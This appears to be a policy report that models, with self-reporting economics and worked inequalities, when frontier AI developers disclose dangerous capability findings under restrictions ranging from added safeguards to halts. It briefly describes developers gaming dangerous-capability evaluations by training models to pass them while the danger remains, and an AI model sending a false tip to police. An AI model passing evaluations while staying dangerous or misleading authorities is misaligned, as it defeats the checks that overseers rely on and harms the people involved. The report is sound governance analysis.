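# How the severity of triggered restrictions affects AI developers' willingness to disclose dangerous findings

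## What triggered restrictions are and why their severity affects reporting

A triggered restriction is a limit on the training, internal use or release of an AI model that takes effect because the model's developer has found or reported a danger. These developers are frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, and they usually learn of a danger before anyone else does. Suppose one of them tests a new model and watches it break into the kind of software that runs power stations, and nobody outside the company knows. If the company tells a regulator, the rules may require extra safeguards, which would take some engineers a few weeks. They may instead require a halt to training, use or release until the company meets certain conditions, which could make it miss a product launch and lose its lead over its rivals. If the company keeps quiet,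 it loses nothing unless the finding comes out some other way.

The halt takes effect only if somebody reports a dangerous finding, and the prospect of a halt is a reason not to report one. The halt may therefore be less safe for the public than it looks, even though it does more against the danger once triggered.

In this report, a finding is evidence a developer has that a model has a dangerous capability, that a safeguard has failed or that the model has caused a serious incident. Disclosure means telling a regulator, other developers or the public about a finding. Severity is how much the developer loses from the restriction in money, time and position against rivals. It does not measure how dangerous the model is. The discovery probability is the chance that a concealed finding comes out anyway, and the concealment penalty is what the developer then loses on top of the restriction. The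 reporting condition is the inequality that holds when the developer's expected loss from reporting is no greater than its expected loss from concealing.

Reporting carries legal risk for a developer even when it triggers no restriction. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time, and that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use the same record. Mild restrictions therefore don't guarantee disclosure, because they limit only the deterrent that the rule itself adds.

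### Where the information can go missing

Before anyone outside an AI developer learns of a danger, the developer has to look for it, accept that what it found crosses the rule's threshold, and tell someone. Information can be lost at each step.

A company that fears what a test will show can test less. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warned that a legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Without skipping a test or lying, testers can spend fewer hours trying to draw a capability out of the model, or stop after it has failed a few times.

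Then somebody has to interpret the result, in most cases an employee of the developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the safety policies that companies publish, quotes one under which the company aims to inform the government "if we assess that a model has reached a CCL", meaning a critical capability level, and if the risk is unmitigated and material. The company makes both judgements before any official learns of the result. The policy scored 50% for information sharing because of vague wording such as "may" and "aim to".

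Finally, a developer that has tested properly and drawn the right conclusion may still say nothing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) expects developers to be especially reluctant to disclose stress-test results that point to inadequate safeguards. A developer can also understate a finding, reporting it as less serious than the developer believes it is, so that a lighter restriction applies. Understatement is harder to catch than silence because there is a report on file.

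The right remedy depends on which of these is happening. A penalty for concealment works against silence, because there is a finding to conceal and probably an employee who knows about it. It does much less to a company that never ran the test, and may even give companies a reason not to test. Outside testers can help with weak testing and lenient interpretation, but they need access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may be more willing to host outside evaluators if the public doesn't see the results, so giving evaluators access may mean disclosing less to everyone else.

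Some reports are late because the developer was slow to detect the problem, not because it concealed it. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this only in late September and notified the department in early October, so most of the delay came before detection.

### From added safeguards to a halt

Possible responses to a finding run from mild to severe, roughly in the order below.

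| Response | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Added safeguards, such as filters on answers or tighter security | Much casual misuse and some theft | Users who get round the filters; a capability that no known safeguard contains |
| Notice to a government or to other developers | Surprise: defenders gain time to repair weak systems and check other models | Anything the model itself does |
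| Limited release to vetted users | Misuse by the general public | Misuse by people with access; theft; accidents inside the company |
| Waiting period before release | Release before outsiders have had time to look | Harm from internal use during the wait; a danger that outlasts it |
| Halt | Further training, use or release of the model, as far as the order extends | Stolen or published copies; similar models at companies that carry on |

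The order is approximate, because a long wait can burden a developer more than a short halt, and so can a notice requirement that reveals a trade secret to a rival. A rule can also combine restrictions from several rows. Under a tiered response, the restriction matches the seriousness of the finding, which gives a developer a reason to understate how serious it is. Under an escalation ladder, restrictions start mild and tighten over time if the developer does not deal with the danger.

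Unlike the other restrictions, the waiting period applies whether or not anyone has found a danger. If every new model has to wait thirty days, a developer that reports a problem on day three waits no longer than one that reports nothing. But MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a November 2026 bill that would require a 30-day government review before release, after which release would generally depend on carrying out the reviewers' recommendations. A bad result could then delay release well beyond thirty days.

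The proposed AI Kill Switch Act is at the severe end of the range. It would have companies report incidents within 15 days to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### How the question arose in AI policy

The question came into AI policy with dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something harmful by trying to get it to do it. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave early access to the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The team concluded that neither the version of GPT-4 it tested nor Anthropic's Claude had dangerous capabilities. It was much less clear what a developer should do if a test did find them. In a survey of 51 experts from around that time, 93% thought that developers should pause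 if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but a pause can take many forms.

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), worked out one version at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their scheme had five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses further training and fine-tuning of that model, holds back similar ones, restricts access to similar ones already in use and stops publishing related research.
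3. Other developers receive notice and pause their work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and puts safety precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold, which might be higher than the danger threshold that set off the pause.

Alaga and Schuett made the restriction severe by design. They called the pause very intrusive and wanted to keep it rare by setting a very high danger threshold that would still catch every dangerous model. They left the specific thresholds, and any tiers for evaluation results, to later work. Without tiers, a model just below the threshold triggers no restriction, while one just above it stops work at every participating company, so developers whose models are close to the threshold have the most to gain from a lenient evaluation.

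Alaga and Schuett recognized that a pause might cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue, weaken its market position and bring bad press. They thought developers might accept that risk only if they trusted the auditor, considered the evaluations objective enough and saw their main competitors join. Competitors joining makes the restriction less severe, because the company that reported falls less far behind when everyone pauses, although it still loses the revenue. But one company could then hurt all the others by triggering a pause, so coordinated pausing could lead developers to raise false alarms as well as withhold real findings. Alaga and Schuett worried that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its competitors, and that a lagging one might want a pause in order to catch up.

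Alaga and Schuett also counted the cost of a pause as a benefit, since it gives developers a reason to invest in safety research and share what they learn. This seems right, but a developer can also avoid a pause by training its model to pass the evaluations while the danger remains, or by running them in a way that keeps the model below the threshold. They discussed both problems, the first of which is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. As countermeasures, they suggested private test sets, some secrecy about methods, and long evaluations with human testers. Whether the pressure to avoid pauses produces safer models or easier tests probably depends a good deal on who controls the tests.

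That may be why so much of the paper is about who would enforce a pause. In the weakest version, developers would pause voluntarily under public pressure, and Alaga and Schuett expected them to be reluctant to publish results at all. Under a contract between developers, a company could still refuse to pause and pay the agreed fine instead. Alaga and Schuett thought a single auditor for all participants came close to the best balance of desirability and feasibility, with a legal duty to follow eventually. The auditor would run the tests, decide whether a model had failed and notify the other companies, so the developer would control none of the three steps at which information could be lost. Developers would still have to agree to the arrangement, and the prospect of losing billions is a reason to decline.

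Alaga and Schuett acknowledged that halting training might not be enough if a model was already very dangerous, and that developers who kept refining their methods during a pause might make a sudden leap when it ended. They also said that the benefits of pausing were plausible in the abstract but had no empirical support yet.

A June 2024 plan for a clearing house inside the US government coined the term "reporting gap" for the obstacles to telling a government about dangerous capabilities. The clearing house would receive evidence of such capabilities and pass it to agencies able to respond. The plan drew on interviews with 66 experts. Companies worried that poor security elsewhere would leak what they shared, exposing trade secrets and damaging their reputations. Some findings also carried legal risk: a tester whose prompts led a model to infer nuclear secrets might face criminal penalties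 for mishandling them. Employees had no whistleblower protection, many had signed non-disclosure agreements, and the government had no clear office to take voluntary reports. Vague definitions of a dangerous capability could lead companies to over-report if they feared liability for silence, or to under-report if they were unsure that legal protection would cover them. The plan did not list the burden of a triggered restriction among these barriers, although it did include a pause in development or deployment among the possible responses to a report.

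In the same year, Kolt and colleagues proposed reducing the burden of reporting by limiting who receives each kind of information, which they called differential disclosure. Only government would receive details of a model's design, training and computing power. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would go to government, independent experts and other developers that also submitted reports. Reports to competitors and experts could be anonymous, though a reader might guess the company from the tests it ran. Developers could pay a bond on joining and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. If reporting became a legal duty, a safe harbour would protect companies from liability arising from their reports, but they would face sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

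These measures make disclosure less damaging for developers. They don't change what happens to the model afterwards, so a developer that expects a halt would still face what may be its largest loss. The bond comes closest to offsetting that loss because it puts money at risk, but the developer forfeits the money only if somebody notices the bad faith. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) again suggested a safe harbour as a way to bring risks to light early enough for action. By then triggered restrictions were no longer hypothetical, as the suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 that year showed.

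In late 2026, US law still required AI developers to disclose little. CNA explained in September that there was no broad federal duty to disclose a dangerous capability that had not yet caused concrete harm. In October, a White House task force declared incident reporting mandatory, but its statement specified no penalty (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). California required reports of critical safety incidents, but *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) found that most of the state's reporting triggers need harm to have occurred. A company that had only seen its model break into power-station software in a test would therefore probably not have had to report it.

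## Models of when a developer reports

Economists modeled self-reporting by polluters and other lawbreakers before frontier AI existed. The standard model is from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In it, people choose whether to commit a harmful act. An authority examines some fraction of the population, always learns the truth about the people it examines, and fines the guilty. People can also report themselves, pay a smaller fine and avoid examination. A guilty person reports if the smaller fine is no more than the full fine multiplied by the chance of examination. For example, if the full fine is $10,000 and the chance of examination is 10%, guilty people report when the smaller fine is $1,000 or less.

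If the fine for reporting is exactly $1,000, someone who reports pays the same as someone who stays silent pays on average. The option to report therefore doesn't make the act more attractive, and the same people commit it as before. The authority saves money because it no longer has to examine those who have reported. People who dislike risk also gain, because they swap an uncertain large fine for a certain small one. Kaplow and Shavell proved that for any enforcement scheme without self-reporting, there is one with self-reporting that produces the same behaviour at a lower cost.

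An AI regulator has less room to offer this discount. The authority in Kaplow and Shavell's model can set the smaller fine at any level, because a fine only moves money from one party to another. A restriction on a dangerous model has to contain the danger, and how much the developer loses depends on the model, the market and how close its rivals are. If only a halt would contain the danger, a regulator that offers a milder restriction in return for disclosure leaves part of the danger in place.

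### The reporting condition

The following adaptation to AI is not Kaplow and Shavell's own. Let c be what the triggered restriction costs the developer, q the discovery probability and F the concealment penalty. A developer that reports loses c. One that conceals has a chance q of losing c + F, so its expected loss is q(c + F). Reporting is no dearer than silence if

c ≤ q(c + F), which is the same as c ≤ qF/(1 − q).

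The table shows how large the concealment penalty must be for the condition to hold.

| Discovery probability | Penalty needed if the restriction costs $100 million | Penalty needed if the restriction costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $400 million | $4 billion |
| 0.5 | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 0.9 | about $11 million | about $111 million |

The restriction appears on both sides of the inequality because a concealed finding that comes out triggers it too. A harsher restriction therefore raises the expected loss from concealment, but only by a fraction q of what it adds to the loss from reporting. The penalty needed to make developers report rises in proportion to the restriction's severity and falls steeply as discovery becomes more likely. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts that penalty by three quarters, so protecting whistleblowers or giving outside testers access may increase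 reporting more than a large increase in fines.

The California law that requires reports of critical safety incidents caps fines at $1 million per violation. With a penalty of that size and a 90% chance of discovery, the condition holds only for restrictions that cost the developer $9 million or less. For a $1 billion restriction, the chance of discovery would have to be about 99.9%. A prosecutor might count several violations, but at q = 0.2, reaching the $4 billion in the table would take 4,000 violations.

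In Kaplow and Shavell's model, nobody can pay more than they own, which also limits the effect of penalties in the billions. A $4 billion penalty that a large developer might survive would bankrupt a small one and go mostly unpaid. Kaplow and Shavell mention a US law on hazardous substances under which failing to report a release can lead to imprisonment, and the threat of prison still deters the managers of a company that has no money.

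The inequality leaves out any gain from delay. A developer that hides a finding for a year can sell the model for that year and perhaps train its successor, so a late restriction may hurt it less than an early one. If the late restriction costs half as much, the penalty needed for a $1 billion restriction at q = 0.5 rises from $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

Developers can also lower q by showing test results to fewer people, keeping less in writing or asking departing staff to sign stricter agreements. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, studied lawbreakers who can spend money to reduce their chance of being caught. One advantage of self-reporting in his model is that people who report don't spend this money. For an AI developer that intends to conceal a finding, hiding it better is worth the drop in q multiplied by c + F. Suppose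 the restriction and the penalty would each cost $1 billion and q is 0.5, so that the reporting condition just holds. If the developer can reduce q to 0.4, its expected loss from silence falls from $1 billion to $800 million, so it would pay up to $200 million for the secrecy. A higher penalty can restore the condition, but it also makes secrecy more valuable to any developer that still prefers to conceal.

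Regulators also need to check for understated reports. In a working paper of the same title, Kaplow and Shavell (1991) let people choose which of several acts to admit to. Under the best scheme, the authority reserves the maximum penalty for false reports and examines people less often the more serious the act they admit to. It never examines people who admit to the worst act, since they have nothing worse to hide. Suppose admitting to the worst act costs $100 and the maximum sanction is $200. The authority would examine half of the people who report nothing and a third of those who admit to an act that costs $50. For AI, this suggests that a regulator should spend most of its auditing effort on developers that report nothing or very little. Officials who have just received an alarming report may find this backwards, and they would still need to investigate the danger itself.

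### How much danger a restriction averts

The inequality applies equally to every developer with the same c, q and F, but real developers differ, especially in how likely a hidden finding is to come out. A finding about a model with millions of users is hard to hide because users may discover the same capability, while one about a model used only by a small internal team could stay secret for a long time. Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, showed that when the risk of getting caught varies between violators, even the best scheme gets reports only from those whose risk is high enough.

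Suppose that developers' chances of being caught concealing a finding are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the penalty for concealment, F, is $1 billion. The share that reports is then F/(c + F), where c is the cost of the restriction a finding triggers. In this model, 90% of developers report a finding that triggers added safeguards costing $111 million, and 30% report one that triggers a halt costing about $2.3 billion.

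Suppose safeguards avert 60% of the harm from a dangerous model, and developers report 90% of findings when safeguards are the response. The policy then averts 54% of the total harm. If the response is a halt, which averts all of the harm from a reported model, and developers report 30% of findings, the policy averts 30%. With these invented rates, the milder response protects the public better because it applies to three times as many dangerous models.

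If the safeguards avert only 5% of the harm when a danger is reported, they avert 4.5% overall, compared with 30% for the halt. At these reporting rates, the two policies avert the same amount of harm overall when the safeguards avert a third of it in reported cases. Filters on a model's answers might well do better than that against casual misuse, but not against theft of the model. How severe the restriction should be therefore depends on the danger, and a regulator has to judge how well the milder measure works before choosing it to get more reports.

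The comparison ignores the fact that some concealed findings come out later. A halt at that point would still prevent part of the harm, so the real figure for the halt would be above 30%. The harm from silence comes mostly from the delay. Rablen and Samuel (2021), in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, summarize an earlier result by Innes that firms that report always clean up the damage, while firms under a scheme without self-reporting clean up only when caught.

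A severe restriction might still help by making developers more careful beforehand, as Alaga and Schuett hoped their coordinated pause would. Concealment weakens this effect. If a developer would conceal a dangerous finding and has a 0.2 probability of being discovered, a restriction that costs it $1 billion more raises its expected loss by only $200 million, a fifth of what the regulator may have intended.

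High reporting rates can coincide with low care for other reasons too, particularly in a market with few firms. Rablen and Samuel modelled firms that compete on output, can spend money to reduce the harm they cause and report under the same kind of condition. In their model, a regulator that aims to improve overall welfare always does better with self-reporting, but firms don't always take more care. When each audit costs the same whatever the firm's size, self-reporting leads firms to take less care if the market is concentrated enough. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading companies, so a high reporting rate may not mean that they are behaving safely. However, firms in the model choose their output before any harm occurs, so it leaves out the customers a firm might lose to a rival after reporting, which could be the largest loss for an AI developer facing a halt.

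### Sanctions that encourage reporting

Governments face a similar choice when they find the first cases of a dangerous disease. If they report the outbreak, the World Health Organization may send medical help, but other countries may stop trading with them. When Peru reported a cholera outbreak in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned its food. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) puts the lost food sales and tourism at $790 million, far more than the epidemic cost Peru in health and productivity.

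The published version of that work, *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011), models the decision to report as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and the others act on what they infer from its behaviour. The government has evidence of an outbreak, which may be wrong, and decides whether to report it. Its trading partners see only whether it reports. If it does not, there may be no outbreak, the country's tests may have missed one, or the government may be hiding one.

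Trading partners can't tell whether a country that has reported nothing has an outbreak, so they may restrict trade with it anyway. Consumers can be cautious too. The 2007 version notes that poultry consumption in France fell by 20% in 2006 before anyone had found bird flu there. Malani and Laxminarayan found that these precautionary sanctions encourage reporting, because a country that already suffers them loses less by coming forward. In the 2007 model, the country reports if the sanctions that follow a report exceed those that apply to silence by no more than the benefit to it of the medical help.

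The same reasoning extends the condition for AI developers. Let w be the cost of restrictions that apply to every developer of a certain kind of model, whether or not it reports a finding, and suppose these restrictions count towards those a report would trigger. The condition becomes c − w ≤ qF/(1 − q). With a $1 billion restriction and q = 0.2, the concealment penalty had to reach $4 billion. If a waiting period already costs every developer $400 million, reporting adds only $600 million, and a penalty of $2.4 billion is enough. However, developers of harmless models also lose $400 million each, and the public waits longer for those models.

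Malani and Laxminarayan found that better detection may not make countries more willing to report outbreaks. When tests become more accurate, a report is stronger evidence of an outbreak, so trading partners respond to it more harshly. Silence also becomes more reassuring, because the tests would probably have found an outbreak, so trading partners relax their precautionary sanctions. Both changes widen the gap between the cost of reporting and the cost of staying silent. Suppose that more accurate evaluations of AI models raise the cost of the restriction after a report from $1 billion to $1.2 billion and lower the cost of general precautions from $400 million to $200 million. The gap grows from $600 million to $1 billion, and the penalty needed at q = 0.2 goes back up to $4 billion.

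Better tests don't always have that effect. In the 2007 version, more accurate tests also make medical help more useful, because fewer reports are false alarms, so the overall effect on reporting can go either way. Malani and Laxminarayan argued there that health agencies cared too much about catching every case and too little about avoiding false alarms. A country that reports a false alarm suffers the sanctions and gains nothing from the medical help. An AI developer that isn't sure whether its test result is real has the same reason to hesitate, so a quick second test by an outside laboratory, before any halt, might lead to more reports.

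Information from outside the government, such as rumours of an outbreak, makes silence less attractive because trading partners who hear it impose precautionary sanctions on a country that says nothing. Malani and Laxminarayan therefore concluded that informal surveillance is less likely to discourage disclosure. In AI, the equivalents would be leaks, whistleblowers and outside researchers who find the same capability. However, the 2007 version warns that better rumours or whistleblowing could still reduce monitoring in some cases, because a rumour that confirms a report can bring harsher sanctions.

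The model also shows why a promise of leniency may not work. Trading partners choose their sanctions after they hear the report, when they care only about protecting themselves, so an earlier promise to be lenient with honest countries isn't credible. The WHO can offer help, but it can't control what the trading partners do. Similarly, an AI regulator might be able to bind itself by law to a mild response, but it can't bind customers, investors or foreign governments, and some of the harm to a developer that reports will come from them.

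The 2007 version suggests audits as a way around this. If the WHO could credibly establish how risky each country was, the safest countries would request an audit to escape precautionary sanctions. Trading partners would then see the unaudited countries as riskier, which would lead the safest of those to request audits too, until only the riskiest remained unaudited. AI developers might also seek audits if customers or regulators were suspicious enough of unaudited models, but this would work only if the audits could tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

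The data at least fit the basic idea. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) found that reports of meningitis fell after vaccination requirements for the Hajj pilgrimage began in 1988, and rose among countries that had not reported before once there was a scheme to supply vaccines.

### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

The reporting condition applies to a developer that already has a finding. A developer that expects a finding it would not want to report can avoid the problem by not running the test. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that can pay to find out how much harm their products do. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good news and keep quiet about bad news. Their silence makes consumers only partly suspicious, because a firm may not know how harmful its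 product is. If disclosure is mandatory, firms must reveal bad news too, so the information is worth less to them and fewer pay for it.

The severity of a restriction directly affects whether a developer tests for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer thinks a test has a 20% chance of revealing one. A clean result would bring in $50 million in sales to cautious customers, and a dangerous one would trigger a restriction. If the test is free and the danger would not come out some other way, testing is profitable on average as long as the restriction costs less than $200 million. If the restriction costs $50 million, the developer expects to gain $30 million by testing. If it costs $1 billion, the developer expects to lose $160 million, so it doesn't test and has no finding to report.

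Mandatory disclosure can even discourage testing. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found, paradoxically, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Polinsky and Shavell's account of what consumers infer helps explain this. When the law requires firms to publish what they know, consumers who hear nothing conclude that the firm never tested. Without the law, silence could also mean that the firm is hiding a bad result, so a seller may have to test and publish to remove the suspicion.

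Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. In their model, voluntary disclosure is better when firms test more and so publish good news often enough to outweigh their silence about bad news. It doesn't follow that AI developers should be free to keep dangerous findings to themselves, because bad news about dangerous capabilities is what the public most needs to hear. A developer that stays silent might fix the problem, but nobody outside the company would know whether it had, and developers of similar models would get no warning.

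Less testing isn't always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, argued that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information before a sale, some of it socially useless, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. That result seems to depend on what each party knows at the start. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure is no longer optimal when owners know more about their assets than buyers do even before investigating them. AI developers are probably in that position, since they have seen how earlier and smaller versions of a model behaved and may have a fair idea of which test would go badly.

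Testing also leaves evidence behind. A costly environmental review by the Coors Brewing Company found that spilled beer at its brewery in Golden, Colorado, was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the violations, which the state would never have known about otherwise, and the state then sought more than $1 million in fines based on that disclosure. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses this case to introduce a model in which an investigation always makes the regulator more likely to learn of the harm.

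Ordinary fines then lead firms to investigate too little. Suppose a factory causes $100 of harm that it could repair for $60. The regulator will find the harm with a probability of 50% if the factory has investigated and 25% if it hasn't. A $200 fine gives the right incentive to a factory that has investigated, because it expects to pay $100 if it does nothing and only $60 if it repairs the harm. But a factory that never investigates expects to pay $50, which is less than the repair alone would cost, so it doesn't investigate and the harm continues.

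Pfaff and Sanchirico's benchmark solution is a higher fine for firms that didn't investigate. In the example, a $400 fine would raise the expected cost of ignorance to $100, and the factory would investigate as long as doing so costs no more than $40. Firms that did investigate avoid the higher fine whether or not they disclose or fix what they found. But the regulator needs to know how hard a firm looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested indirect signs of effort: how the regulator detected the violation, whether the firm disclosed it, and what the firm did to correct it.

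The same point can be adapted to AI with another inequality. A developer that doesn't test a dangerous model has nothing to conceal, so F doesn't apply to it. If the danger comes out anyway, with probability q₀, the developer loses c plus the legal penalty U for not having tested. Leaving aside the cost of the test and any commercial benefit from good results, it has reason to test and report only if c ≤ q₀(c + U). Without a test there are no results to leak, so q₀ is probably lower than q, in which case U has to be higher than F. With a $1 billion restriction, a drop in the chance of discovery from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the penalty needed from $4 billion to $9 billion.

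A regulator could require the tests, and Polinsky and Shavell agree that disclosure should be mandatory if the government can perfectly control how much firms find out. But real testing rules leave gaps. For example, US rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. A required AI evaluation would probably have similar gaps.

### Developers that care about safety and reputation

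All of these models leave out motives other than money. Many people who run AI companies say they worry about the dangers of AI, and some probably do. The inequality can include this concern as a term D, the amount the developer would pay to avoid the harm that it thinks a report would prevent. Reporting then costs the developer no more than silence if c ≤ q(c + F) + D.

If q is 0.2 and the fine is negligible, a developer reports a finding that triggers a $1 billion halt only if D is at least $800 million. For a finding that triggers $50 million of added safeguards, the threshold is $40 million. A developer with a moderate concern for safety might therefore report under the milder rule and conceal under the harsher one.

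D may also be smaller than the developer's concern for safety suggests, because it counts only the harm that a report would prevent. A developer that cares a lot about safety can add safeguards or stop using the model without telling anyone. It then expects a report to add mainly a warning to others and whatever help the government can give. If it expects less careful rivals to overtake it during a halt, it may even believe that reporting makes the world more dangerous, which makes D negative. Outsiders have reason to distrust that belief because it is convenient for the developer, but it could be sincere.

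Concern for safety probably does more good at the testing stage. A developer that wants to know whether its model is dangerous will run tests that it expects to lose money on, and it can't fix a problem it hasn't found.

Reputation can encourage or discourage reporting. If a cover-up is discovered, the developer loses customers, staff and the trust of officials, and this loss, B, adds to the concealment penalty. But a report can bring bad press and lawsuits, at a cost of A. The condition for reporting becomes c + A ≤ q(c + F + B) + D. In the earlier example, the halt costs $1 billion and q = 0.2. With a negligible fine and no concern for safety, the damage from exposure has to reach $4 billion before the developer reports if reporting does not harm its reputation, or $4.5 billion if reporting does $100 million of reputational damage.

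A would be lower if reports were confidential, or if customers had seen enough of them to treat them as routine. A could even be negative if people came to see reporting as a sign of an honest company. A gain in reputation worth $40 million would then be enough to get a developer to report the finding that triggers $50 million of safeguards, but it would make little difference to a developer facing a halt that costs $1 billion.

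## Models of tiered restrictions, escalation and compensation

Besides increasing what a developer stands to lose by concealing a finding, a regulator can reduce what the developer loses by reporting it. The regulator can match the restriction to the danger, tighten it only if milder steps fail, limit how long a halt lasts, pay the developer that reports, or make its rivals stop too.

### Understating a finding

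Under a tiered response, a developer decides how serious a finding to report as well as whether to report one. The reporting condition applies here too, with s, the saving from reporting a lower tier, in place of c, and with q as the chance that this particular understatement comes out. Honesty costs no more than understating as long as

s ≤ qF/(1 − q).

A developer is probably more likely to be caught telling a big lie than a small one. If it slightly understates a model's capabilities, it can blame a noisy test. If it reports that a model cannot attack power stations when its own logs show the model doing so, it has no such excuse, and more of its staff will know the report is false.

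The table takes a developer with a finding in the top tier of three, and a penalty of $500 million.

| Understatement | Chance that it comes out | Largest saving at which the developer stays honest | Saving if the tiers cost $100m, $200m and $300m | Saving if they cost $100m, $200m and $1,000m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tier | 0.2 | $125m | $100m | $800m |
| Two tiers | 0.4 | $333m | $200m | $900m |
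| Three tiers (reporting nothing) | 0.7 | $1,167m | $300m | $1,000m |

When the tiers cost $100 million, $200 million and $300 million, every saving is below its limit, so the developer reports honestly. It also reports less serious findings honestly. For example, hiding a bottom-tier finding saves $100 million, which is below the limit of $125 million.

Now suppose the top tier is a halt that costs $1 billion. The developer still won't hide the finding completely, because silence has an expected cost of $1.05 billion. But it can report the finding as second-tier and pay $200 million for certain. There is a 20% chance that the regulator catches the understatement, in which case the developer must also pay the $800 million it saved and the $500 million penalty. The expected cost of understating is therefore $460 million. The regulator gets a report, orders the second-tier safeguards and has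 no particular reason to suspect a problem.

Tiers lead developers to report serious findings only if large understatements are easier to catch than small ones. If every understatement had a 0.2 chance of being discovered, whatever its size, the limit would be $125 million throughout, and developers would report findings in the bottom tier and conceal everything more serious, even with the evenly spaced tiers. Tiers are weakest where the cost jumps, usually at the step up to a halt.

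To close the gap in the example, the regulator could raise the penalty to $3.2 billion or the chance of catching a one-tier understatement to 62%. It could also add six tiers between $200 million and $1 billion, so that understating by one tier never saves a developer more than $125 million. But neighbouring tiers would then be more alike, making it harder for the regulator to prove that a developer had chosen the wrong one. If the chance of catching a one-tier understatement fell to 10%, the limit would fall to $56 million and the extra tiers would achieve nothing.

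An expensive top tier also requires more auditing of reports in lower tiers. Under Kaplow and Shavell's auditing rule, a regulator would need to audit one in six reports in the $200 million tier if the tiers are evenly spaced, but 62% if the next tier is a $1 billion halt. In their model, every report is truthful once this auditing is in place. If audits miss a quarter of understatements, the 62% rises to 82%.

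Audits can also find guilt by mistake. Kaplow and Shavell point out that when this happens, everyone punished for a false report is innocent, because the guilty have all confessed. An AI regulator whose tests sometimes exaggerate a model's capabilities would likewise fine honest developers for understating them. It probably shouldn't impose a $500 million penalty based on one disputed test.

Employees may know that a report is understated, and some may have helped to understate it. In *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime*, Angelucci and Han (2015) modelled firms in which an employee can benefit himself in a way that harms his employer and the public, for example by ignoring a time-consuming safety rule. When the employee confesses before an accident, the best scheme in their model only partly reduces the firm's sanction but lets the employee off completely if he is risk-neutral. For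 AI, this suggests that an evaluator who softened a test result should be able to come forward without punishment, while the company's penalty should be only partly reduced. When the firm reports an employee, Angelucci and Han would again only partly reduce its sanction, but would punish the employee in full. They note that American and European schemes often protect employees in that case too.

### Starting mild and tightening later

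The idea of an escalation ladder owes much to *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book about how governments enforce rules on business. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and move up only when a company fails to cooperate. In one example, the steps are a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally the permanent loss of a licence. They drew the steps as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. A company that starts to cooperate returns to mild treatment.

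Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a regulator has little influence if its only power is a drastic one. An agency that can only take a television station off the air will hardly ever dare to do it, and the stations know this. An AI regulator that could only order a halt might face the same problem when a large company reported a moderately serious finding. To avoid ordering the halt, officials could understate the finding themselves by deciding that it was below the threshold.

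Mild first steps may also help regulators get information. Braithwaite watched inspectors in coal mines and nursing homes and found that those who arrived as tough enforcers learned little. Friendlier inspectors got tips, for instance from safety managers whose head office had refused to pay for a repair. But some staff talked partly because they feared punishment themselves, so they would have less reason to talk to an agency that never punished anyone. These are field observations, not measurements, but they concern disclosure directly.

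How escalation affects the reporting condition depends on whether the developer thinks it can fix the problem. Suppose a report first triggers $50 million of safeguards, and a $1 billion halt follows only if the danger remains after 90 days. A developer that sees a 20% chance of failing to fix it expects to lose $250 million by reporting. At a discovery probability of 0.2, the concealment penalty needed to induce reporting is $1 billion, compared with $4 billion for an immediate halt. A developer that is sure it can't fix the danger expects to lose $1,050 million, slightly more than from an immediate halt. Escalation therefore encourages developers to report dangers they know how to fix, but not the others, which are probably worse.

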